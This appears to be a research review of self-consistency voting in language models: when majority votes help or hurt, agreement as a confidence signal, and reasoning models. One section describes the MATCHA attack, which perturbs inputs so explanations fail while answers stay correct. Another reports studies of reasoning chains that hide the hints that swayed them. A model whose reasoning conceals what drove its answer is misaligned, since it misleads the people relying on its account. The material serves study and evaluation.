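The convergence rule extends a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about juries choosing between two verdicts. If the jurors vote independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror's chance is worse than even, that probability approaches 0.

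Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, treat the theorem as the special case of self-consistency with only two possible answers. With more than two, an accuracy above 50% is still sufficient for the vote to succeed in the long run, but no longer necessary. They tested this with 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The correct answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems but was the most frequent answer on 45%, so most successful votes had less than half of the samples behind them. The vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and changed little after that.

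Independent samples can still share errors, although Condorcet's condition of independence seems to rule this out. Once the prompt is fixed, the tokens in one sample don't influence the next, but every sample comes from the same distribution. If that distribution favours a wrong answer, independent draws will keep producing it.

Errors in different samples are correlated when measured across questions. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy ones that a model gets right 90% of the time, and half are hard ones that it gets right 40% of the time. On average, a sample is wrong 35% of the time. If errors were independent, two samples on a randomly chosen question would both be wrong 12.3% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). They are actually both wrong 18.5% of the time, because a question that produces one wrong sample is more likely to be a hard one.

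Bay and Yearick looked for both kinds of dependence in data from five separate sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, with a correlation of about 0.0007. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of 0.40. So the samples behaved like independent draws, but the vote still stopped at 45%.

Repeated runs of an agent, which carries out a task as a series of actions, seem to share errors even more. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote over three runs of the same task added at most 2 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that an early wrong action commits a run to a wrong path, and that the runs tend to go wrong in the same way.

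### Two answers, and a mixture of questions

With two possible answers, the vote's accuracy can be worked out exactly. If each sample is right with probability $p$, a vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are:

$$10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

With two possible answers and five independent samples, a majority vote is correct 68.3% of the time when each sample is correct with probability $p = 0.6$, and 31.7% of the time when $p = 0.4$. Voting raises accuracy by 8.3 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by the same amount in the second, because it favors the more probable answer whether or not that answer is correct.

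A real test contains questions of both kinds, and the average can behave differently from either. Return to the test with half of its questions at 90% and half at 40%, and suppose that each has only two possible answers. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Samples | Questions at 90% | Questions at 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 35.2 | 66.2 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 31.7 | 65.4 |
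| 7 | 99.7 | 29.0 | 64.4 |
| 41 | 100.0 | about 10 | about 55 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The average rises by about a point and then falls well below its starting value. Condorcet's theorem requires its condition to hold for each question, so an average juror accuracy of 65% does not guarantee that the majority's accuracy will approach 100%.

The order of the rise and the fall comes from how much two extra votes can change. They matter only if the existing vote was decided by a single vote. Going from $2M-1$ samples to $2M+1$ changes the accuracy on a question by

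$$\binom{2M-1}{M}\,[p(1-p)]^M\,(2p-1)$$

which is positive above 50% and negative below it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 for the questions at 90% and 0.24 for those at 40%. Raised to higher and higher powers, 0.09 vanishes much faster. The easy questions have almost nothing left to gain after three samples, while the hard ones go on losing.

Taking more samples can lower accuracy on a test that includes questions the model usually gets wrong. This contradicts a common claim about the method, which Roitman (2026) makes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples, meaning that it never goes down. With two possible answers, the claim is true of a single question that the model gets right more than half of the time.

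### Rising and falling accuracy in practice

The formal treatment comes from Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. They call a question easy if a vote over infinitely many samples gets it right and difficult if it doesn't. In their two-answer model, a share $\alpha$ of the questions is easy, with accuracy $p_1$ above one half, and the rest are difficult, with accuracy $p_2$ below it. The average rises and then falls if two conditions hold. The easy questions must lie further from 50% than the difficult ones, which means $p_1 + p_2 > 1$, and the step from one sample to three must be a net gain:

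$$\alpha\,(2p_1-1)\,p_1(1-p_1) > (1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)\,p_2(1-p_2)$$

(The preprint's theorem prints the condition on $\alpha$ the wrong way round. The version here follows from the formula for two extra votes, which its proof also uses, and agrees with its worked examples.) The best number of samples is then, up to rounding,

$$m^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

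For the test in the table, this gives 2.8, which agrees with the peak at three samples. The best number of samples is sensitive to the mixture of easy and hard questions. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, it was 5 when 60% of the questions were at 85% and the rest at 40%, but 30 when the easy questions were at 65% instead.

Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as more samples are added. If a single sample is correct 60% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, average accuracy falls from 35.0% with one sample to 33.8% with three, then rises to 34.6% with five and eventually approaches 50%. A trial with only three samples would wrongly suggest that voting was harmful.

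Chen and colleagues looked for these shapes with GPT-3.5-turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions about high-school physics, common misconceptions, graduate-level science and fact-checking. They collected 400 answers per question and drew from them to simulate votes of different sizes. On physics and fact-checking, accuracy first rose and then fell as the votes got larger. Their conference slides class 53% of the physics questions as easy and 47% as difficult. Larger votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the difficult ones. On one difficult fact-checking claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time.

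GPT-3.5 is an old model, and two features of this experiment made a fall in accuracy more likely than in other settings. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so one of them can easily collect more votes than the right answer. The temperature was also 0.1, which makes samples repeat one another. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy rise up to 40 samples, but they used higher temperatures, and many of their problems asked for a number, so wrong answers could be spread across many values.

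*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates* notes, however, that if the correct answer is the most common one on most questions in a test, average accuracy can keep rising with larger votes even though they do worse on some questions. Finding those questions requires measuring the effect of voting on each question separately.

### Worse on most questions, better on average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares the expected accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples with that of a single sample on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It defines voting as having "backfired" on a question if the vote was less accurate. The paper tests two small models that were not trained for long reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Each model produced at least 64 samples per question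 at a temperature of 0.7.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

The 95% confidence intervals for the backfire rates run from 49.5% to 63.6% for Qwen and from 59.1% to 71.7% for Llama. Bahuguna formed his hypotheses using 47 of the questions and publicly fixed his predictions before analysing the other 151. He predicted a backfire rate of at least 33% for both models, and on those 151 questions found rates of 60.3% and 65.6%. Chemistry, which makes up nearly half of the set, had the highest rate for both models.

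Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average because the gains are larger than the losses. When voting fails, a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, so the correct answer has a probability below 50% and accuracy on that question can fall by less than 50 points. When voting succeeds on a question with four options, the correct answer may have had a probability just above 25%, so accuracy can rise by almost 75 points. If accuracy falls by 15 points on each of 57 questions and rises by 26 points on each of another 43, the average rises by 2.6 points, about as much as Qwen's did.

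The high backfire rates are also less surprising given how often the votes were wrong. A vote over 64 samples usually returns the most probable answer, and Qwen's votes were right about 37% of the time, so the most probable answer was wrong on roughly 63% of the questions. Voting lowers accuracy on all of these except the ones where the model almost never gives the correct answer, because accuracy there is already near zero. The convergence rule therefore predicts a backfire rate somewhat under 63% for any model that scores 37%. By the same reasoning, a model whose votes are right 90% of the time can have a backfire rate of at most about 10%. The rate also counts every loss equally, so a question where accuracy drops from 3% to zero counts as much as one where it drops by 47 points.

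Qwen's average accuracy didn't fall as GPT-3.5's had. On the 151 questions, it stayed within about half a point at every vote size. Bahuguna confirmed that GPQA Diamond contains the mixture of easy and difficult questions that Chen and colleagues describe, with accuracy varying between questions far more than chance would produce. Such a mixture therefore makes it possible for average accuracy to rise and then fall as votes are added, but doesn't guarantee it.

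### Why cheap signals did not pick the right questions

If we could tell in advance which questions voting would harm, we could take a single sample for those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna calculated how the models would score if someone who knew the answers chose the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64. Qwen would score 48.6% and Llama 44.0%. These upper limits are somewhat too high because the same samples were used to choose the number and calculate the score. He estimates the realistic gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

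He then tried two gates, simple rules that decide from a few samples whether to take more. The agreement gate draws eight samples and returns their most frequent answer if at least 75% of them share it. Otherwise it votes over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, a tenth of a point below a full vote. It saved about a third of the samples but gained none of the extra accuracy. None of the 22 settings he tried did meaningfully better than a full vote.

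High agreement was a poor sign of a correct answer. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the shared answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6% (10 of 35), slightly below the 30.4% (24 of 79) it reached when agreement was under 50%. That difference is too small to mean much. Bahuguna says he has no explanation for why agreement fails here.

However, the gate's design seems to explain part of the flat result. If six of eight samples share an answer, a vote over 64 would almost always return the same one. If they don't, the gate takes the larger vote anyway. Either way, it probably returns the model's most likely answer, so its score can hardly differ from that of a full vote, whether or not agreement predicts correctness.

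The entropy gate fails for another reason. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token is certain. The gate averages entropy over all the tokens in four samples and accepts their most frequent answer if the average is low. Qwen's outputs were about 600 tokens long, and only one token was the answer. The average entropy was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, so the gate was measuring uncertainty about wording. On the 151 questions, Qwen scored 31.8% whether it used the gate, a full vote or a single sample.

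Measuring confidence at the answer token didn't help either. Bahuguna collected new samples from Qwen and compared the probability of the letter it chose with that of the next-best letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the most frequent answer, the typical odds in favour of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one, probably because the chain has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the samples differ in their chains. Across the whole test, correct samples were somewhat more likely than incorrect ones to show very high confidence at this token (82.0% against 76.2%). But he found no detectable difference between correct and incorrect samples for the same question, which are the ones a vote has to choose between.

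### How far the result reaches

The evidence comes from two small models on one benchmark, whose wrong options are designed to be plausible. Llama's single samples were barely more accurate than guessing, so Qwen is the stronger case. Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, whose errors may be distributed differently, but couldn't on his budget. One was unavailable from the service he used, and the other two often ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

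The paper has three versions. In the original, which a workshop accepted, Bahuguna attributed both gate failures to confidence not tracking correctness. He withdrew that explanation in the second version after the measurements at the answer token, and no reviewer had seen this new material. He also reported that a method based on Chen and colleagues' work could estimate the best number of samples from only eight. In the third version, he marked this claim as unsupported because the result held under only 14 of 20 random seeds, and he had required 16. He also disclosed that three of the questions used to form his hypotheses were among the 151 meant to test them. The backfire rates and average accuracies are the same in all three versions.

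## What does agreement between chains say about the answer and the reasoning?

Bahuguna's agreement gate, which did not improve accuracy on graduate-level science questions, was based on an idea from the first paper on self-consistency. Wang and colleagues found that, on GSM8K, the share of chains that agreed on the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy. They proposed treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence, so that voting gives some indication of when an answer is unreliable. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) calls this built-in calibration a key advantage of the method.

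The vote already shows how much the chains agree, and people now use this agreement for more than choosing an answer. According to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), developers also use it to decide which questions to pass to a more expensive model and when to give no answer. These uses depend on agreement reliably indicating correctness on the questions being asked, which may be much harder than grade-school arithmetic.

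### From votes to a confidence score

The simplest confidence score treats 90% agreement between chains as a 90% chance that the answer is right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) calls a model well calibrated if its confidence "reliably tracks the probability that the answer is correct".

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts $N$ questions into groups with similar confidence and, for each group $b$ of $n_b$ questions, compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

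$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model's samples agree 90% of the time on 60 questions, and the vote is right on 45 of them (75%). On another 40 questions, the samples agree 50% of the time, and the vote is right on 20 (50%). The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that agreement distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If a model's agreement is 70% on every question and 70% of its majority-vote answers are right, its ECE is zero, but agreement is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure how well agreement ranks right answers above wrong ones. Spearman's rank correlation is positive if answers with higher agreement tend to be correct more often, and zero if there is no such tendency. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong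 answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The share of samples that are correct can't exceed the agreement, because the correct answer can't have more votes than the most frequent answer. If agreement is 30%, at least 70% of the samples are wrong. Low agreement is therefore a reliable warning about any single chain, though the most frequent answer may still be right. High agreement doesn't guarantee that any sample is correct, because all the samples can share the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues' phrase covers only the warning from low agreement, but a system that accepts an answer because 90% of the chains support it also relies on high agreement to indicate that the answer is correct.

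### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats in every response. For each question, they compared the greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 responses had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

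In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while fully repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Fully repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes, and a vote can't correct them.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, the consistency-based detector, samples several responses, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and both question sets.

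| Detector | Errors that varied | Errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fell below chance in most cases because repeated errors show almost no disagreement, while some correct answers do, so the detector rates the wrong answers as safer. This follows largely from the test's design. The only errors it includes are those with complete agreement, which a detector based on disagreement cannot identify. The detector's performance in ordinary use also depends on how common such errors are. A temperature of 0.5 makes repetition more likely than a higher one would, and the questions test recall more than step-by-step reasoning.

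The trained classifier's weaker results are more informative, because the way the errors were selected did not guarantee them. Even with access to the model's internal state, the classifier had more trouble separating repeated errors from correct answers.

Another model often doesn't make the same error. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a fully repeated error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on another model's internal state as it read the answer. Adding this classifier improved detection of repeated errors for all four models.

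### Agreement on hard questions

Ding measured how well agreement predicts correctness across whole tests, including questions on which the samples disagreed. The data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model) and two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Several participants often ran the same question with their own prompts, and together they produced 265,000 samples on 394 questions.

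Agreement and the correctness of the vote were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The rank correlations ran from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. (Since an answer is either right or wrong, these figures understate the link a little. If half the answers are right and no two questions have the same agreement, even a perfect ordering scores only about 0.87.)

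| Model and prompt | Mean agreement, GPQA | Vote accuracy, GPQA | Wrong when agreement is at least 80%, GPQA | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, direct | 76% | 40% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Mini, direct | 80% | 52% | 39% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Full GPT-4.1, direct | 89% | 48% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

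The full model's samples agreed with each other most, but its answers were no more accurate than mini's. On 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.41, equal to the gap between its mean agreement and its accuracy. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but did not test this.

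Most of these figures describe agreement between direct answers, because only one of the three comparisons asked for a chain of thought. There, the chains barely changed mini's mean agreement, but they lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28% and the ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. The improvement in rank correlation was less certain, and on AIME it was too small to distinguish from chance. Because self-consistency votes over chains, the 28% error rate is a better guide to it than the 48%.

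Research on models that take both images and text has found similar results. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared agreement with other measures of confidence across 16 combinations of model and dataset. Agreement was better calibrated in all 16 when the models wrote out their reasoning, and it then had the lowest ECE of three measures in 13. Without written reasoning, a measure based on the model's own probabilities was best in 13.

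Nobody recorded which model versions the participants in Ding's study used, and the participants may have shared code. Ding later repeated the comparison between mini and the full model on 48 GPQA questions, using known versions. The full model's answers again agreed with each other more (89% against 82%), and both models scored 48%, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference in calibration.

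A smaller check used three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples on each of the same 48 questions. These models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer. When agreement reached 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. Opus had the highest agreement, at 94%, but Sonnet was slightly more accurate. Sonnet's agreement was also a much better guide to correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.44 for Opus.

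Models from different companies also made the same errors. When GPT-4.1 and Haiku both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases (67%), compared with the roughly 31% expected from their general preferences for certain letters. GPT-4.1 matched Sonnet in 10 of 14 cases and Opus in 6 of 12, though the match with Opus could be chance.

These rates are not directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' much lower 9.6%, because the two studies counted different things. Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, allowed free-form answers and required the second model to repeat the error in every sample. A second model is therefore a more independent check when there are many possible wrong answers.

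### Agreement on a letter

On multiple-choice questions, samples can also agree because the model favours a certain letter when it is unsure, regardless of which answer that letter labels.

Ding tested whether models choose answers by content alone, using 48 GPQA questions, with each letter correct on twelve of them. GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times in the original option order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders. A model choosing by content alone would pick the same option most often in all three orders. Mini did so on only 35% of the questions and the full model on 56%. Both models also chose D about 15% or 16% of the time, before and after shuffling, although D was originally correct on a quarter of the questions.

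The test shows that the winner on GPQA often depends on the order, and Ding concludes that a meaningful share of the apparent confidence comes from position. But the figures cover all 48 questions, including those with low agreement, where even a small effect can change the winner, so they don't show how many high-agreement answers depended on position.

Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for the full model. A preference for certain letters can't easily explain the drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters before shuffling and random shuffling would keep them roughly even. With 48 questions, the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be partly chance.

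### Where agreement remains informative

In Ding's experiments, agreement was a better indicator of correctness on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt. This is probably because wrong answers can spread over many numbers on AIME but over only three options on GPQA, where even random answers agree at least 25% of the time. Wrong answers can also spread over many numbers on GSM8K, which probably helps explain the strong correlation there.

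Even when answers are numerical, the level of agreement isn't the probability that the answer is right. On AIME, the full GPT-4.1 had a mean agreement of 46% but a vote accuracy of 17%. To get a probability, a user has to measure how often answers at each level of agreement are right, using the same model and similar questions.

Agreement also helps reduce the number of samples needed, even where it is a poor guide to correctness. When Ding simulated stopping once the chains reached a consensus, the average number of samples fell from 50 to about 20 with no loss of accuracy.

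Passing low-agreement questions from GPT-4.1 mini to the full GPT-4.1 lowered the score on GPQA. It scored between 30% and 36%, depending on the agreement threshold, while using mini for every question scored 40%. The full model was no better at the hard questions it received.

Other confidence signals were not clearly better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for its estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, with wide uncertainty on all three. Combining the signals may not improve the vote much, since weighting by confidence hardly ever changed the winner in Althoubi's study.

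### Correct votes from faulty chains

Agreement is even weaker evidence that the reasoning is correct, because the vote counts only the final answers. For example, when asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM wrongly answered yes with greedy decoding. Two sampled chains answered no. One of them gave the population as about 88,000 for Albany, Georgia and about 95,000 for Albany, New York, and Wang and colleagues note that neither figure is exactly correct. The answer is still right because it depends only on which city is larger.

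Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for such cases deliberately. Their method, MATCHA, makes small changes to a question that are meant to spoil a model's explanation while leaving its correct answer alone. It looks for changes that maximise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how far the change disturbs the model's predictions in the explanation, $\mathcal{L}_a$ measures the same for the answer, and $\lambda$ adjusts for their lengths.

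One version of the attack inserts random tokens into the question, about one for every five already there. It then uses the model's gradients, which estimate how much each token affects $\mathcal{L}$, to replace the most influential insertions. Another model rejects replacements that seem to change the question's meaning. The other version slightly alters the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which an ordinary user could not do. Either attack counts as successful if the answer is still correct but GPT-3.5-turbo judges the explanation to be wrong.

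In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. With stray tokens such as "amps-bal" in the question, a small DeepSeek model still gave the correct total of 16, but its explanation then counted "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with 2 balloons and reached 18.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on simple equations, GSM8K and StrategyQA. These are averages over the three sets, as a percentage of the questions each model had first answered correctly:

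| Model | Inserted tokens: only the explanation fails | Inserted tokens: the answer becomes wrong | Altered representation: only the explanation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7 | 30.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 42.1 | 7.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 11.3 | 50.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7 | 42.2 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (distilled) | 11.1 | 46.7 | 15.2 |

The inserted tokens made the answer wrong far more often than they spoiled the explanation alone, although the paper's title suggests that answers are robust and reasoning fragile. Much of the effect also needed no search, since random insertions succeeded 10.0% of the time on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, compared with 14.7% for the full method. The judge is another source of doubt because it matched human annotators only about 80% of the time. If it wrongly rejected one sound explanation in ten, that error alone would add several percentage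 points to a success rate.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about self-consistency is that the models wrote the answer before the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues chose this order so that a damaged explanation couldn't change the answer, but it also means that the answer couldn't have depended on the written steps. The models' original accuracy on GSM8K was only 10% to 25%, and LaMDA had likewise gained nothing from reasoning that followed its answer. The experiment shows that a model can attach a bad explanation to a correct answer it has already given, but it doesn't measure how often bad reasoning accompanies a correct answer when the reasoning comes first, as it does in self-consistency.

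### What a chain can leave out

A chain with no visible mistake can also omit what led to the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the prompt, selecting the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and checking whether the chain mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that suggested answers and patterns in the demonstrations swayed models whose chains never mentioned them. *Lie to Me* also describes a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues that extended such tests to two reasoning models, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

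Young tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. The exact rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, since three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 points apart.

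Resampling doesn't remove the effect of a hint in the prompt, because the hint changes the answer distribution from which every sample comes. Suppose the hint lowers the correct answer's probability from 60% to 35% and raises a wrong answer's from 20% to 50%. A single sample then gives that wrong answer half the time, a vote over 41 samples gives it about 85% of the time, and a vote over 200 gives it about 99% of the time. The agreement would look like confirmation even though the same hint biased every chain.

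With a weaker hint, the correct answer can still win the vote because only a minority of samples follow the hint. Young ran each question once at a temperature of zero, so the results don't show how often a hint would change the outcome of a vote.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness, because a chain is a short summary of a large computation and can leave out the hint while still describing steps that mattered. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the usual test labelled at least 80% of the chains unfaithful in every setting. But when they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. Where the answer changed, the model was using the chain even though the chain did not mention the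 hint.

They also drew 128 samples for each hinted question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 such chains mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference to this chance when the hint was metadata or black squares marking an option.

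Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with the professor's hint as evidence that many chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. The 90% figure could arise even if each chain rarely mentioned the hint. If each had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 chains would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. Someone who read all 16 would probably learn of the professor's influence, but someone who saw only the winning answer and one chain that reached it usually would not.

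## Do reasoning models still gain from voting?

A majority vote removes a slip when chains that reach the correct answer outnumber those that don't. A reasoning model can also correct a slip within a single chain by checking its work. In the apple problem, a model that has written "23 − 20 = 13" may then notice that 13 + 20 is 33, not 23, and redo the subtraction. The models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2022 weren't trained to do this, so a slip usually reached the final answer.

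*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format, not on the content of the reasoning. R1-Zero still came to write much longer chains, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single sample.

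This leaves a vote fewer mistakes to correct, but it still corrects some. With voting, R1-Zero scored 86.7%. (An account from early 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives 71.0% for a single sample, which makes the gain from voting look nearly twice as large.)

### One sample against a vote

DeepSeek also voted over 64 samples from its finished model, R1, and from smaller "distilled" models trained on R1's outputs. For comparison, it tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured votes over 512 samples from newer open models, on tests including GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. The DeepSeek-8B in its results is a Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1. The last column of the table gives the gain from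 voting as a share of the single-sample error rate.

| Model | Test | One sample | Vote | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2024 | 16.0% | 26.7% | 13% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | AIME 2024 | 55.5% | 83.3% | 62% |
| R1 distilled, 14B | AIME 2024 | 69.7% | 80.0% | 34% |
| R1 | AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 30% |
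| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% | 11% |

Voting improved the accuracy of all the reasoning models, some by a lot. The distilled 7B model was right on a little over half of its single samples, and voting added 28 points, presumably because on many questions the correct answer came up only some of the time but was still the most common one. GPT-4o had far more errors to correct but gained only 4 points, because its most common answer was nearly always wrong.

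AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran the distilled 14B model on AIME 2024 repeatedly, and single runs scored between 56.7% and 80.0%, averaging about 69%. The best run equalled the score DeepSeek reports for a 64-sample vote. DeepSeek averages its one-sample figures over 64 samples per question, which removes most of this noise, but small differences between vote scores mean little.

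Voting over 64 samples gave R1 the right answer on 26 of the 30 questions. At least one sample was correct on 27 questions, so a perfect method of choosing among the samples could have added only one more. By contrast, on about one in five competition mathematics problems, the correct answer was among the older PaLM 2-L's eight samples but lost the vote.

DeepSeek argues that one long chain is a better use of computation than many short ones, because separate samples cannot build on each other. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and voting over 16 of its samples, about 11,400 tokens in total, barely improved on that. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. But a long chain can still go wrong and never recover. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the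 reason voting still helps, since each new sample starts again from the question.

### Voting near a perfect score

Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that the method has become wasteful for strong models. Loo tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one sample. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points with 20 samples. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose until about ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15.

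The objection to the extra sampling is strong. If Pro answered all 500 questions, the 1.6-point gain is eight more correct answers for 7,000 additional chains, or 875 chains per additional correct answer. Sampling three chains per question would have produced six of those eight with 1,000 additional chains.

The evidence that voting has stopped working is much weaker. Loo acknowledges that both benchmarks leave these models little room to improve, yet Pro's rise from 98% to 99.6% removed four-fifths of its errors. Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so its gain of 0.4 points is a single question, and a slight decline could also be just one or two questions.

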